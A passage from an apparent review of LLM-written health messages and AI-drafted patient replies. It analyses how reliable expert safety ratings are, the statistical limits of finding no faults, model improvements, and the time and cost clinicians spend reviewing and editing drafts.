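A high average score can hide the few bad messages that determine whether a programme is safe, because it weights every message equally. If raters gave 98 out of 100 messages a 6 on a seven-point scale and two dangerous ones a 1, the average would be 5.9, which is higher than GPT-4's average for appropriateness in the cardiac study.

The published figures show signs of such messages. The professionals in the cardiac study gave GPT-4 an average of 5.44 for appropriateness, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.09. If every score had been 3 or more, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 1.95, so some scores must have been below 3. Haag and colleagues do not say which responses these were. Some may have been harmless messages sent at a bad time, since the raters judged the decision to send as well as the wording.

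A source can have a higher average score and still produce more low-scoring texts. In the osteoarthritis study, GPT-4's accuracy scores had a higher mean than the specialists' but also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.73 against 1.10. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of GPT-4's texts fall below 3 points, compared with about 5% of the specialists'. Comparing means is therefore not enough to tell which source produces more bad texts. These figures don't show that GPT-4 was more dangerous, though, because a low score on that scale may only mean that a text mentioned few treatments.

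The clearest case comes from a different setting, AI-written explanations of doctors' notes. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 15 experts each rated the same ten explanations. Medical accuracy averaged 4.49 out of 5, but 87.3% of the 150 separate safety verdicts were "clinically safe", leaving about 19 that were not.

Harmful messages can be too rare to change an average much and still reach most people in a long programme. In Huo and colleagues' study, heart patients received six messages a week for six months, or about 156 each. If an LLM wrote each message afresh and each had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 79% of patients would receive at least one harmful message, though most might never act on it.

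A few studies report harm separately from quality, and others could too. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, three clinicians independently read each reply. They scored its quality and also marked it 0 for no safety concern, 1 for a minor concern to correct before use, or 2 for unsafe advice. These marks are easy to count, and a single unsafe reply shows up in the count even if the other replies score well.

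### What it means to find no faults

Some studies report no harmful messages. Willms and Liu, for example, found nothing inappropriate in 13 lessons. Such results are more reassuring the more texts the reviewers read.

Let *p* be the true share of faulty messages. If faults occur independently, the chance of seeing none among *n* messages is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 13 messages and a true rate of 10%, this is 0.9 multiplied by itself 13 times, or about 25%. A clean result would be quite likely even though one message in ten was bad. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

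*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If experts find no faults in 13 messages, the upper limit on the true fault rate is about 21% at 95% confidence. For 24 cases, the number in one small physician pilot, the limit is about 12%. The true rate may be far lower or even zero. Dividing 3 by the number of messages gives the approximate limit.

The calculation assumes that the reader notices every fault. If readers catch only a share *d* of faults, the ceiling rises to the figure above divided by *d*. How well reviewers do in practice is a question for other experiments, but the effect of catching only half is easy to work out:

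| Messages read, with no fault found | Highest plausible rate if readers catch every fault | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 57% |
| 13 | 21% | 41% |
| 24 | 12% | 23% |
| 39 | 7% | 15% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

The 21% ceiling also assumes that the lessons are independent of one another, which is doubtful for LLM-written messages. Willms and Liu's lessons came from one model, similar prompts and a single theory, and the researchers refined their prompts along the way. If the model misunderstands a point, the mistake may appear in several lessons or in none. In the extreme case, where the lessons are either all right or all wrong, reading 13 is no better than reading one, and the ceiling is 95%. The correct ceiling is somewhere between 21% and 95%, probably much nearer to 21%.

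The messages must also be a fair sample of what people will receive. Bayala and colleagues' 39 clean texts give a ceiling of 7% across the three models, but a programme would normally use one model, and 13 texts from one model bring the ceiling back to 21%. *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, on leaflets for people recovering from intensive care, reports no harmful content in the nine texts that human evaluators read. The researchers had selected these nine from 72, so the ceiling of 28% applies only to leaflets that have passed a similar selection.

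None of this is a serious obstacle for a message bank, because experts can read every message instead of relying on a sample. It matters for live generation, where a team has to decide from a test batch whether the model is safe enough to run. Ruling out a fault rate above 1% takes about 300 messages with no faults, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Of the expert rating studies described here, only Calle and colleagues' had specialists read more than 450 texts, and those specialists found many faults.

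### Do newer models make fewer errors?

Most of these ratings concern GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or other models that are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to newer models. The best way to find out is to put the same questions to an old model and a new one. No published test of this kind seems to exist for health-behaviour messages, but two urologists have run one on information for patients with testicular cancer.

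Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put 61 questions to GPT-4o in December 2024 and repeated them word for word with ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. They judged each set of answers against the European guidelines in force at the time, and rated 53 answers (86.9%) fully accurate in 2024 and 57 (93.4%) in 2026.

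The difference is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.125), but the test had little chance of reaching significance because it uses only the questions whose verdict changed. Four verdicts changed, all from faulty in 2024 to accurate. If changes in either direction were equally likely, four would all go the same way one time in eight, which is the reported *P* value. Four changes cannot give a smaller *P* value, and reaching the usual threshold would have taken six in the same direction. The result is therefore compatible with a real improvement.

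The errors also became milder. Of the eight faulty answers in 2024, Ekenci and Altan classed four as incorrect and four as partly accurate but misleading. In 2026 none was plainly incorrect, but four were still misleading and could lead a patient to the wrong conclusion. One of the four still gave radiotherapy a larger role than the guidelines do, two oversimplified how doctors assign a stage to the disease, and one overgeneralised some stage-specific treatment recommendations.

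The average score for overall quality and usefulness rose from 3.75 to 4.82 on a five-point scale, a much larger improvement than the one in accuracy. Ekenci and Altan knew which year each answer came from, which may have raised the later scores. But if the gain is real, the remaining errors now appear in better-written text.

The test questions also covered harder material than most health-behaviour messages do. A text suggesting a walk after dinner has far fewer facts to get wrong than an answer about cancer staging, so 6.6% probably overestimates the rate of factual errors in simple exercise messages from a current model. The figure may be closer for messages about medicines. It also excludes faults that depend on the recipient, such as exercise advice sent to someone who is ill, because the 61 questions were not about particular patients.

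Accuracy depends on the choice of model as well as its age. Bayala and colleagues collected all their texts on a single day, and average accuracy scores still ranged from 3.31 to 4.58. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, a study of leaflets about jaw disorders, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of four models, including the much older GPT-4. A team can't apply a published error rate for one model to another, or even to the same product a year later. It needs to test the model it intends to use, with its own prompts, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

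## How much work did review take in the small studies?

When a model writes the messages, reading them can become the largest task left for people. *Prompting a Large Language Model to Generate Diverse Motivational Messages* (Cox, Abdul and Ooi, 2023) compared 250 exercise messages written by online crowd workers with sets of 250 written by GPT-4. The workers took 73 seconds per message on average, and GPT-4 took about six. At those rates, 250 messages take people about five hours to write and take GPT-4 25 minutes, and the model can run unattended.

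Cox and colleagues did not time any checking, though they warned that programmes would need extra measures to make sure the messages were true. GPT-4's messages in the main set averaged 18.7 words, which most adults can read in about five seconds. Judging them takes longer. One advised people to seek guidance from "vice presidents of program development" to improve their fitness routine. (The researchers had supplied short phrases as inspiration, and this was one of them. The crowd worker who got the same phrase ignored it.)

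Suppose that checking a message takes 30 seconds, whoever wrote it. With human writers, checking takes up less than a third of the work, 30 seconds out of 103. With GPT-4, it is nearly all of the human work, although the total falls by about 70%. That saving disappears if the team uses GPT-4 to produce several times as many messages and has an expert read them all.

In the smoking study by Calle and colleagues, specialists read samples totalling roughly 600 of about 3,000 AI-written messages. The team's tobacco treatment group could provide only seven specialists, too few to read all the messages.

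Reviewers also have to read the messages they reject. If reading a message takes time *r* and a share *q* of messages pass, each usable message takes *r*/*q* of reading time. The specialists judged 71% of ChatGPT's messages ready to use, so a team that discarded the rest would read 1.4 messages for each one it kept. They judged 19% of BLOOM's messages ready, so the team would have to read more than five. A free model can therefore cost more than a paid one once the specialists' time is included.

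### Reports that needed few edits but saved no time

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, asked physicians to review AI-drafted reports and rate the effort. The reports described how well people with chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure or diabetes, were keeping to their treatment. Software gathered each patient's medication list, device readings and a brief dialogue. Qwen3-8B, a small language model that could not send anything to patients, then drafted a few sentences per topic on what had happened, why it mattered and what to do next. The physician read the draft on a single page, with charts beside the sentences they supported, and could edit any sentence before approving the report.

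Three physicians reviewed 24 cases, apparently eight each. The sample leant towards higher-risk patients, with 14 urgent cases, eight that needed attention and two that were stable. After each case, the physicians scored 12 aspects of the draft from 1 to 10. A score of 5 represented their usual practice of writing the report themselves, which typically took 15 minutes or more.

The drafts averaged 4.86, close to the physicians' own standard. They scored highest for describing the patient's adherence accurately (5.25) and lowest for recommending what to do about it (4.42). The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.3%). They raised one minor concern, which they corrected during review, and found no safety-critical problem. But they gave the drafts only 4.79 for time and effort saved, not significantly different from 5 (*P* = 0.233).

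The 8.3% is approximate because the physicians chose among four bands (unmodified, less than 10%, 10–30% and more than 30%) rather than counting changed words. A physician could have ticked "less than 10%" after changing one word or rewriting a sentence or two.

Zhang and colleagues call the result an "accountability paradox". A physician who approves a report is responsible for all of it and can't know in advance which 8% needs changing, so they have to check the other 92% too, however good the draft is. Zhang and colleagues add that malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI, while physicians remain fully liable for what they sign.

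Suppose a physician spends 13 minutes checking a report and two minutes correcting it. A perfect model would eliminate the two minutes of correction but not the 13 minutes of checking. Reducing the checking time would require a safe way to check less or a change in who is responsible for mistakes.

### Does the paradox hold?

The argument is plausible, but the pilot hardly tests it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that review took about as long as manual writing, but they didn't time either task, so a rating of 5 could mean 14 minutes or 16.

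The individual ratings are not very informative either. For time saved, one physician's ratings averaged 4.00, another's 5.38 and the third's 5.00. If the scores were whole numbers, the published averages and spread imply that the third physician entered a 5 for all eight cases. That physician may have considered each case and chosen 5 every time, or may have entered 5 without having noticed how long each case took.

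With only three raters, the average could easily have been different. Treating the 24 ratings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.4 to 5.1, but they aren't independent, because each physician gave eight of them and had their own standards. An interval based on the three physicians' averages runs from about 3.0 to 6.6, which is consistent with either a clear saving or a clear loss.

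The researchers also did not record how much of each draft the physicians checked. They inferred from the ratings that the physicians checked everything, but other explanations fit just as well. The physicians were using a new tool, mostly on worrying cases. They may also spend most of the usual 15 minutes working out how the patient is doing, so a draft would save only the typing, even if they trusted it completely. To separate these explanations, researchers could time physicians on similar cases, with some responsible for the final report and others only advising a colleague who signs it.

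*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* provides some support from a different setting. It reports that when clinicians answered patients' messages, the extra time they spent reading cancelled out the time they saved in drafting.

*Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, the study of leaflets about jaw disorders, provides evidence against the paradox. Two specialists kept their own time logs. They took 18.5 minutes on average to rewrite a leaflet themselves and 5.1 minutes to review and revise a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, a saving of 72%. Their review also improved the drafts' accuracy, which a separate panel rated at 3.23 out of 5 before review and 4.49 after. The leaflets that the specialists had rewritten without AI scored about the same (4.48).

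The true saving may be smaller than 72%, which the researchers describe as an estimate. The same two people handled the same 15 topics both ways, so if they rewrote the leaflets first, they already knew what each draft should contain. The reviewed leaflets were also about 27% longer than the drafts, which is a lot of text to add in five minutes while also reading the draft.

The amount of review work may have differed between the two studies because a specialist can check a general leaflet from existing knowledge, while the physicians had to check each report against one patient's medicines, readings and conversation, which takes time even when the draft is right.

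Most messages in a bank are like the leaflets but much shorter. A behavioural scientist can check a text that suggests a walk after dinner in seconds. Messages generated live are more like the reports, because the reviewer has to check facts about the person. If a message mentions yesterday's missed tablet, the reviewer has to look up whether the person missed it. The paradox is therefore a more serious objection to reviewing live messages than to reviewing a bank, though no study has tested it in either case.

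### Drafts that nearly all needed editing

Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, counted the corrections that nurses wanted to make to a weaker model's drafts. They worked at a hospital in Huaian, China, and used Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. The model wrote in Mandarin for people with bladder cancer who were receiving immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumour. The drafts contained patient education and advice about symptoms, with far more medical content than a text encouraging exercise. They answered prepared questions and scenarios, and none went to a patient.

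Two specialist nurses independently read each draft and put it in one of four categories. A minor edit meant the clinical content was acceptable but the wording, tone or layout needed work. A major edit meant correcting a clinically important problem, such as a missing warning sign. The nurses marked a draft for withholding or rewriting if it was unsafe, misleading or beyond routine editing. A urologist, oncologist or pathologist then ruled on some drafts.

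| Type of draft | Number | No edit | Minor edit | Major edit | Withhold or rewrite | Sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General education | 56 | 0 | 44 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Explaining pathology results | 42 | 4 | 23 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Explaining biomarkers | 36 | 0 | 21 | 13 | 2 | 24 |
| Advice on symptoms | 54 | 3 | 34 | 14 | 3 | 25 |
| All | 188 | 7 (3.7%) | 122 (64.9%) | 52 (27.7%) | 7 (3.7%) | 78 (41.5%) |

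Before any rewriting, nurses did 376 readings of the 188 drafts and doctors did at least 78 more, or about 2.4 expert readings per draft.

The doctors' share of the work partly reflects the hospital's rules. The nurses disagreed about only 48 drafts, but the rules also required doctors to review certain kinds of content regardless of the draft's quality, including all 16 drafts about possible serious immune reactions. Messages about walking or vegetables would rarely trigger such rules. The category closest to those messages is general education, which included advice on self-care at home. Only 16% of its 56 drafts went to a doctor, though all of them needed editing.

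Many of the edits had little to do with safety. Reviewers most often edited drafts to simplify the language, in 63 of the 188 drafts. The next most common reasons were insufficient advice on when to seek help (39), missing statements of uncertainty or of the need to consider the patient's full clinical picture (34) and missing warning signs (26).

These results are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues', because their 8.3% is the share of the text that physicians changed, whereas Diao and colleagues' 96.3% is the share of drafts that needed any change. If a physician changed one sentence in every 12-sentence report, about 8% of the text would be changed, but 100% of the reports would have needed a change. Neither study's figure can be converted into minutes, because a minor edit might take ten seconds or several minutes, and Diao and colleagues did not measure the nurses' workload.

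Much of the correcting was also due to the choice of model. Diao and colleagues gave the same tasks to six other models, most of them much newer. For pathology, biomarkers and symptoms together, 47 of Qwen2-7B's 132 drafts needed a major edit or worse, compared with five for GPT-5.5, the best of the others. Running the smaller Qwen2-7B locally reduces the hospital's need to send clinical information to an outside company, but nurses would spend more time correcting its drafts.

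Someone would still have to read all 132 of GPT-5.5's drafts to find those five. If reading a draft takes two minutes and a major correction takes ten more, review averages 5.6 minutes per draft for Qwen2-7B and 2.4 minutes for GPT-5.5. A perfect model would reduce the average only to two minutes. Once a model is fairly good, reading takes up most of the review time, and further improvements in the model do little to shorten it. This part of the accountability argument holds even if nobody faces a lawsuit.

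### No log for health-behaviour messages

No published study of LLM-written health-behaviour messages seems to report how many minutes each message took to review, the reviewers' staff grade or the cost. Willms and Liu did not report how many hours their review took, and Harrison and colleagues left their review to later research.

In *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence*, the researchers reviewed all 83 reminders for accuracy, clarity and fit with the intended technique, but they do not report how many people did the review or how long it took. They give more detail about the patient survey, for which they recruited 181 people in 131 minutes and paid each $3 for a ten-minute questionnaire, or $543 in total before any platform fees.

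*HIV and Substance Use Reduction for Youth Experiencing Homelessness* describes a project in which Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, wrote 146 messages. The team checked them for repetition and chose 70 to show to young people, so staff read about two messages for every one they kept. The young people received a $20 gift card per meeting. The paper gives no cost for the staff's reading, although the team included research nurses and a nurse practitioner specialising in HIV.

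An Australian programme that did not use an LLM recorded its staff time and costs in much more detail. *Evaluation of the Healthy Living after Cancer text message-delivered, extended contact intervention* reports the staff time for each task, an hourly cost of A$43.85 and a total of A$85 per participant. When the software could not recognise a participant's answer to a question about goals, a researcher triggered the reply by hand. This happened 613 times and took about a minute each time. A minute of staff time cost 73 cents, almost five times the 15 cents for sending a text.

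These figures allow a rough estimate of what review might add to the cost. The programme sent 9,502 messages to about 115 people. If an LLM had written each message live and a member of staff had spent a minute checking it, review would have taken 158 hours and cost about A$60 per participant, raising the total cost by 70%. Checking a bank of 550 messages once, at the same rate, would take nine hours and cost about A$3.50 per participant. The one-minute figure comes from a different task, and a real review could take much more or less time, but for any given time per message, checking live messages would cost 17 times as much as checking the bank.

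The hourly rate also depends on who can do the job. Cushing had behaviour change experts appraise his team's asthma messages. He told Lahiri, Brennan and colleagues that AI can "lack expertise that you really can't identify unless you have the expertise yourself" (*Expert Eyes on the Black Box*, 2025). If he is right, a junior assistant costs less but will miss some of the problems an expert would catch.

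A useful log of review would record:

- **Reading and correcting time**, separately and by the clock. Better models mainly reduce the correcting, so a combined figure would soon be out of date.
- **The readers**: their profession, seniority and hourly cost, and how many of them read each message.
- **The material**: the length of each message, and whether the reader checked it against general knowledge, a guideline or a recipient's record.
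- **The decision**: approval, edit or rejection, with the kind of fault. Shortening a sentence and correcting a dose should not count as the same edit.
- **Referrals and waiting**: which messages went to a second person, how much of that person's time they took and how long each message waited. A two-week wait is tolerable for a bank, but a prompt to resist a cigarette is useless an hour late.
- **Overheads**, such as training reviewers, writing their instructions and meeting to settle disagreements. The Australian programme, for example, logged 8.5 hours spent training 16 staff for its interviews.
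- **Use**: how many messages the programme kept and how many people received each.
- **The same entries for human-written messages**, including the time spent writing them.

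## What do studies of clinicians editing AI replies add about cost?

No published study seems to have logged the review of LLM-written health-behaviour messages, but hospitals log a similar task. When a clinician answers a patient through an electronic health record, the software records the time of each click. In some hospitals an LLM now drafts the reply first, so researchers can compare reply times with and without drafts, and compare each draft with what the clinician sent. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses 146,681 sets of patient message, AI draft and final reply from about three months at Stanford Health Care.

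Hospitals introduced these portal drafts because their clinicians could not keep up with patients' messages. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*).

Reviewing a portal draft differs from reviewing a health-behaviour message. The draft answers a known patient's question, so the clinician often has to check it against that patient's record. Somebody would otherwise have had to write the reply, so review saves time whenever it is quicker than writing. A programme that generates exercise prompts live has no human writer to replace, so every minute of review adds to its cost. A message bank is closer to the portal case, because somebody would otherwise have had to write the messages.

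### The first trials

Stanford ran one of the earliest pilots in July and August 2023, with 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. GPT-4 drafted replies inside software from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, and clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank reply. Read time ran from when a clinician last opened the patient's message to when they made that choice, and write time ran from then until they sent the reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither time changed significantly, although clinicians described a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

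The clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. That average gives equal weight to clinicians who answered few messages and those who answered hundreds. Across all messages, they used about 1,400 of 9,621 drafts, or 14%.

Clinicians used the drafts so rarely that the pilot could easily have missed a real time saving. Total time per reply rose by an average of 12 seconds, from about 260, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 6 seconds to an increase of 29. But this average covers all replies, and only about one in nine began with a draft. If each of those drafts had saved half a minute, the average would have fallen by only three to five seconds, too little for the pilot to detect.

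In a randomised trial at the University of California San Diego, 25 physicians received AI drafts immediately and 27 received them later. Another 70 physicians served as a comparison group. Hu and colleagues report that, across 10,679 replies, access to drafts significantly increased reading time and reply length but did not change replying time. In examples from the trial, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries and rewrote the substance. The extra length took no more writing time, but it helps only if patients needed it.

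### Relief without a time saving

The Stanford clinicians' average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the pilot they mostly agreed that the tool would save time, and afterwards they mostly agreed that it had, although the logs showed no saving. In another live trial that Hu and colleagues describe, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought the drafts could reduce mental effort, and 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

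Clinicians' reports of relief and the logged times could both be accurate. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes just as long, and hospitals have good reason to value that when burnout is common.

The evidence that drafts relieve clinicians' workload is weaker than the evidence on time, though. The Stanford study had no control group, and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys. The average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks. Two drafts a week seem unlikely to lower anyone's workload score by 14 points, unless the survey respondents used far more than their colleagues. Enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the fall.

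The San Diego trial had controls, but Hu and colleagues don't list a burden scale among its outcomes. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals AI enhances physician-patient communication* (2024) still credits the drafts with relieving "cognitive burden". That claim seems to rest on physicians' comments, which ranged from calling the drafts a helpful start to calling them ineffective.

A team that wants to know how much it costs to review its messages should therefore time its reviewers. Asking them whether the work felt manageable is also worthwhile, because tired reviewers may leave or stop paying attention, but the answers can't be converted into hours.

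### Drafts that nobody used

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts overall, and changes to the prompt raised the rate from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

The system also drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages never received one. If the 19.4% refers to messages that the professionals did answer, then out of 100 drafts, about 20 were for messages that got a reply, and the professionals used about four. If they glanced at each draft for five seconds, they would have spent about two minutes looking at drafts for every one they used, so each used draft would have had to save more than that to be worthwhile. They may have ignored many of the drafts,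 and so spent less time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports more than 55,000 messages, so even a very short glance at each draft would add up to hours.

Clinicians who used a draft did not necessarily send it unchanged. In one of the live trials in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits.

In a Dutch hospital study covering 14 specialties over 16 weeks, extra reading cancelled out the time saved in drafting. Replies took an average of 157 seconds with AI drafts and 153 seconds without them.

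### Faster and slower at the same hospital

*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports on a large study from Columbia University's medical centre. Its headline seems to contradict its summary, which links adoption of the tool to longer turnaround time, the time a patient waits for an answer.

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) describes an analysis of 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. Turnaround was 8.6% longer overall after the hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Yesil explains that the two results come from different comparisons.

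If both figures are right, replies written without a draft must have taken longer than before. If clinicians used drafts for 20% of replies, as in the early pilots, the other 80% would have taken about 15% longer. Clinicians may have lost time reading drafts they then discarded. But patients may also have sent more messages, or the clinic may have changed in some other way, and an observational study at one site can't easily separate these causes.

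The 29.5% figure probably overstates the benefit too. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they probably used drafts for simple questions, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Turnaround is also a poor measure of labour, because a message that waits a day and then takes two minutes to answer has a turnaround of a day. In New York, turnaround fell by 6.76% even though professionals needed slightly more steps in the inbox.

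Columbia's drafts did not reduce evening work overall. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft lowered the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points. For messages that arrived outside clinic hours, it raised that share by 4.52 points, perhaps because a ready-made reply tempts clinicians to answer from home. Yesil reports that the after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours.

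### How much of a draft would a clinician change?

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much clinicians would edit a draft reply without waiting for them to edit it. The Dartmouth team used about 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians from 2020 to 2024, mostly in primary care. Almost all of these went into training models, and the test sets contained 100 to 300 messages each.

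No clinician in this study edited a draft for a real patient, because the hospital network did not yet use LLMs for live messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* misleadingly describes it as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft responses.

The method treats a clinician's own reply as the target. A second LLM, trained as a judge, takes each sentence of that reply and looks for the same content in the draft. Content that appears in both is a match (*M*). Content found only in the clinician's reply is an addition (*A*) that the clinician would have to make, and content found only in the draft is a deletion (*D*). The score is

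2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

Suppose a clinician's reply makes four points, the draft makes ten, and two points appear in both. That counts as two matches, two additions and eight deletions, for a score of 4/14, or 29%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the commercial models, at 26%, when its prompt described the themes of a good reply. About 20% of the content in its drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 25% after special training. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that such models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25–26%.

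This reduction is measured against an odd baseline. The formula's denominator, 2*M* + *A* + *D*, counts the work of deleting the whole draft point by point and then writing the whole reply, which no clinician would do when one click gives a blank page. In the example above, starting from a blank page takes four additions, whereas editing the draft takes two additions and eight deletions. Editing is quicker only if a deletion takes less than a quarter of the time of an addition, even before counting the time to read the draft. The same condition applies to Gemini's drafts, which also have 20% matching content. The 25–26% is therefore not an estimate of time saved compared with writing from scratch.

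Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so a draft that differs from a clinician's reply is not always faulty. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another clinician, it scored 24%, about the same as the best models.

The comparison of content is more informative than the score. It shows how often each kind of content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts by three small models, before and after the researchers trained them on themes that clinicians value:

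| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts before training | Drafts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Medical planning, such as ordering a test | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Coordination of care, such as promising to get in touch | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

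The untrained models explained and advised when clinicians would have asked for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft discussed her medication and diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. That edit changes the whole reply, so the physician could not have made it by trimming the draft.

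Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing one from scratch. He offered what he called a guess that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of the content for drafts to bring substantial benefit. The team has not yet timed any editing. The physicians in Zhang and colleagues' pilot changed only about 8% of their reports and still reported no clear time saving, so editing less than 30% may not be enough when the reader has to check everything.

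Better models seem to reduce the editing that replies need. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, six clinicians who did not know the source of each reply rated the effort of editing it on a four-point scale. Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while systems the hospital had built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The researchers did not measure how long the editing took.

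### Timing the edits themselves

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) did time the doctors in *Editing with AI*. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, such as whether patients should rest completely afterwards. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change.

| Method | Average time, all answers | Average time when the doctor changed the draft |
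|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | – |
| Editing the draft directly | 28 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Instructing the model | 46 seconds | 85 seconds |

When doctors edited directly, they changed only 24% of the drafts. The averages imply that reading and accepting an unchanged draft took them about 21 seconds. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer themselves, so the time saved came from the drafts they left unchanged.

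The drafts were also much longer than the answers doctors wrote, at about 356 characters against 90. Seegmiller and colleagues' method would have counted at least three-quarters of the average draft as superfluous, yet the doctors left most drafts unchanged. People accept much in a finished text that they would not have written themselves, so comparing drafts with their own writing overstates how much they will edit.

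Clinicians may have accepted some of the replies too readily. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". A visible timer may have encouraged this, and a stricter reviewer would have taken longer.

Clinicians edit far more in live portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, describes the need for edits before sending as near-universal. Clinicians probably edit more there because portal messages, unlike the cataract questions, often depend on the patient's record.

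Poursoltan and colleagues studied physicians' edits to AI-drafted messages. According to Cheng's (2026) summary in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. To use invented figures, five interpretations at three minutes each take 15 minutes, while 40 corrections to appointment details at 30 seconds each take 20 minutes. A hospital might therefore save more time by giving the model access to the calendar than by improving its medical knowledge.

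### From patient replies to motivational texts

The cataract answers are the closest match to motivational texts because they were general and fairly short. At 28 seconds each, including edits, it would take 74 hours to review everything the Australian cancer programme sent and a little over four hours to review a bank of 550 messages, about half as long as at a minute per message. A 160-character text is less than half as long as the average cataract draft, so reading could be faster, but judging the behaviour change technique as well may use up the time saved. These estimates don't cover live messages that mention facts about the recipient, which take longer to check.

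Accepting a health-behaviour message should also take less time than editing one. If editing a message takes nearly as long as writing a new one, a team building a message bank from a large supply of generated messages may do better to delete the weak ones than to repair them. The exception is when it is short of messages for a particular technique or group of people. Clinicians don't have this option because each patient needs an answer.

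Poursoltan and colleagues' result suggests another way to reduce the work of review. Motivational texts will rarely need scheduling edits, but other small corrections will recur, such as shortening a sentence or replacing a difficult word. The nurses in Huaian most often asked for simpler language. If a reviewer makes the same correction 50 times, the team should change the prompt, generate the messages again and check that the new prompt hasn't introduced a different fault.

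The 20% rate of use does not mean that a team reviewing messages before delivery should expect to discard four in five. Clinicians can ignore a draft because they find it wordy, because typing "yes, I'll send it" is quicker, or because they never looked at it, so the unused 80% were not necessarily rejected. Reviewers in pre-delivery review can't ignore a message.

Despite the finding of "no change in time", any time a health-behaviour programme spends checking live messages would add to its costs. At Stanford, a reply took about four and a half minutes with the tool available, roughly the same as before. Clinicians spent much of that time reading the patient's question and thinking about the case, which a reminder to take a walk doesn't require.

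Most of the content missing from the Dartmouth drafts, such as questions about symptoms, doesn't apply to one-way texts, because recipients can't reply. Unneeded content is easier to prevent in these texts than in portal replies, because a prompt can ask for very short messages, as Harrison and colleagues' prompt did.

Live review would also need reviewers to be working when messages have to go out. Columbia's clinicians could leave a late message until morning, but someone would have to review a prompt to resist an evening cigarette that same evening.

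## Does review catch unsafe or inaccurate messages?

To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know which messages are faulty before review. The surest way is to plant errors among sound messages and count how many the reviewers miss. A PubMed search found no study that did this with health-behaviour messages. Research on portal drafts rarely does it either; the outcomes Hu and colleagues list in their review are mostly ratings of the drafts, rates of use and time spent. The nearest evidence is one small experiment in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. That setting is different, and the replies have more medical content than a text about walking.

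### Four errors among 18 drafts

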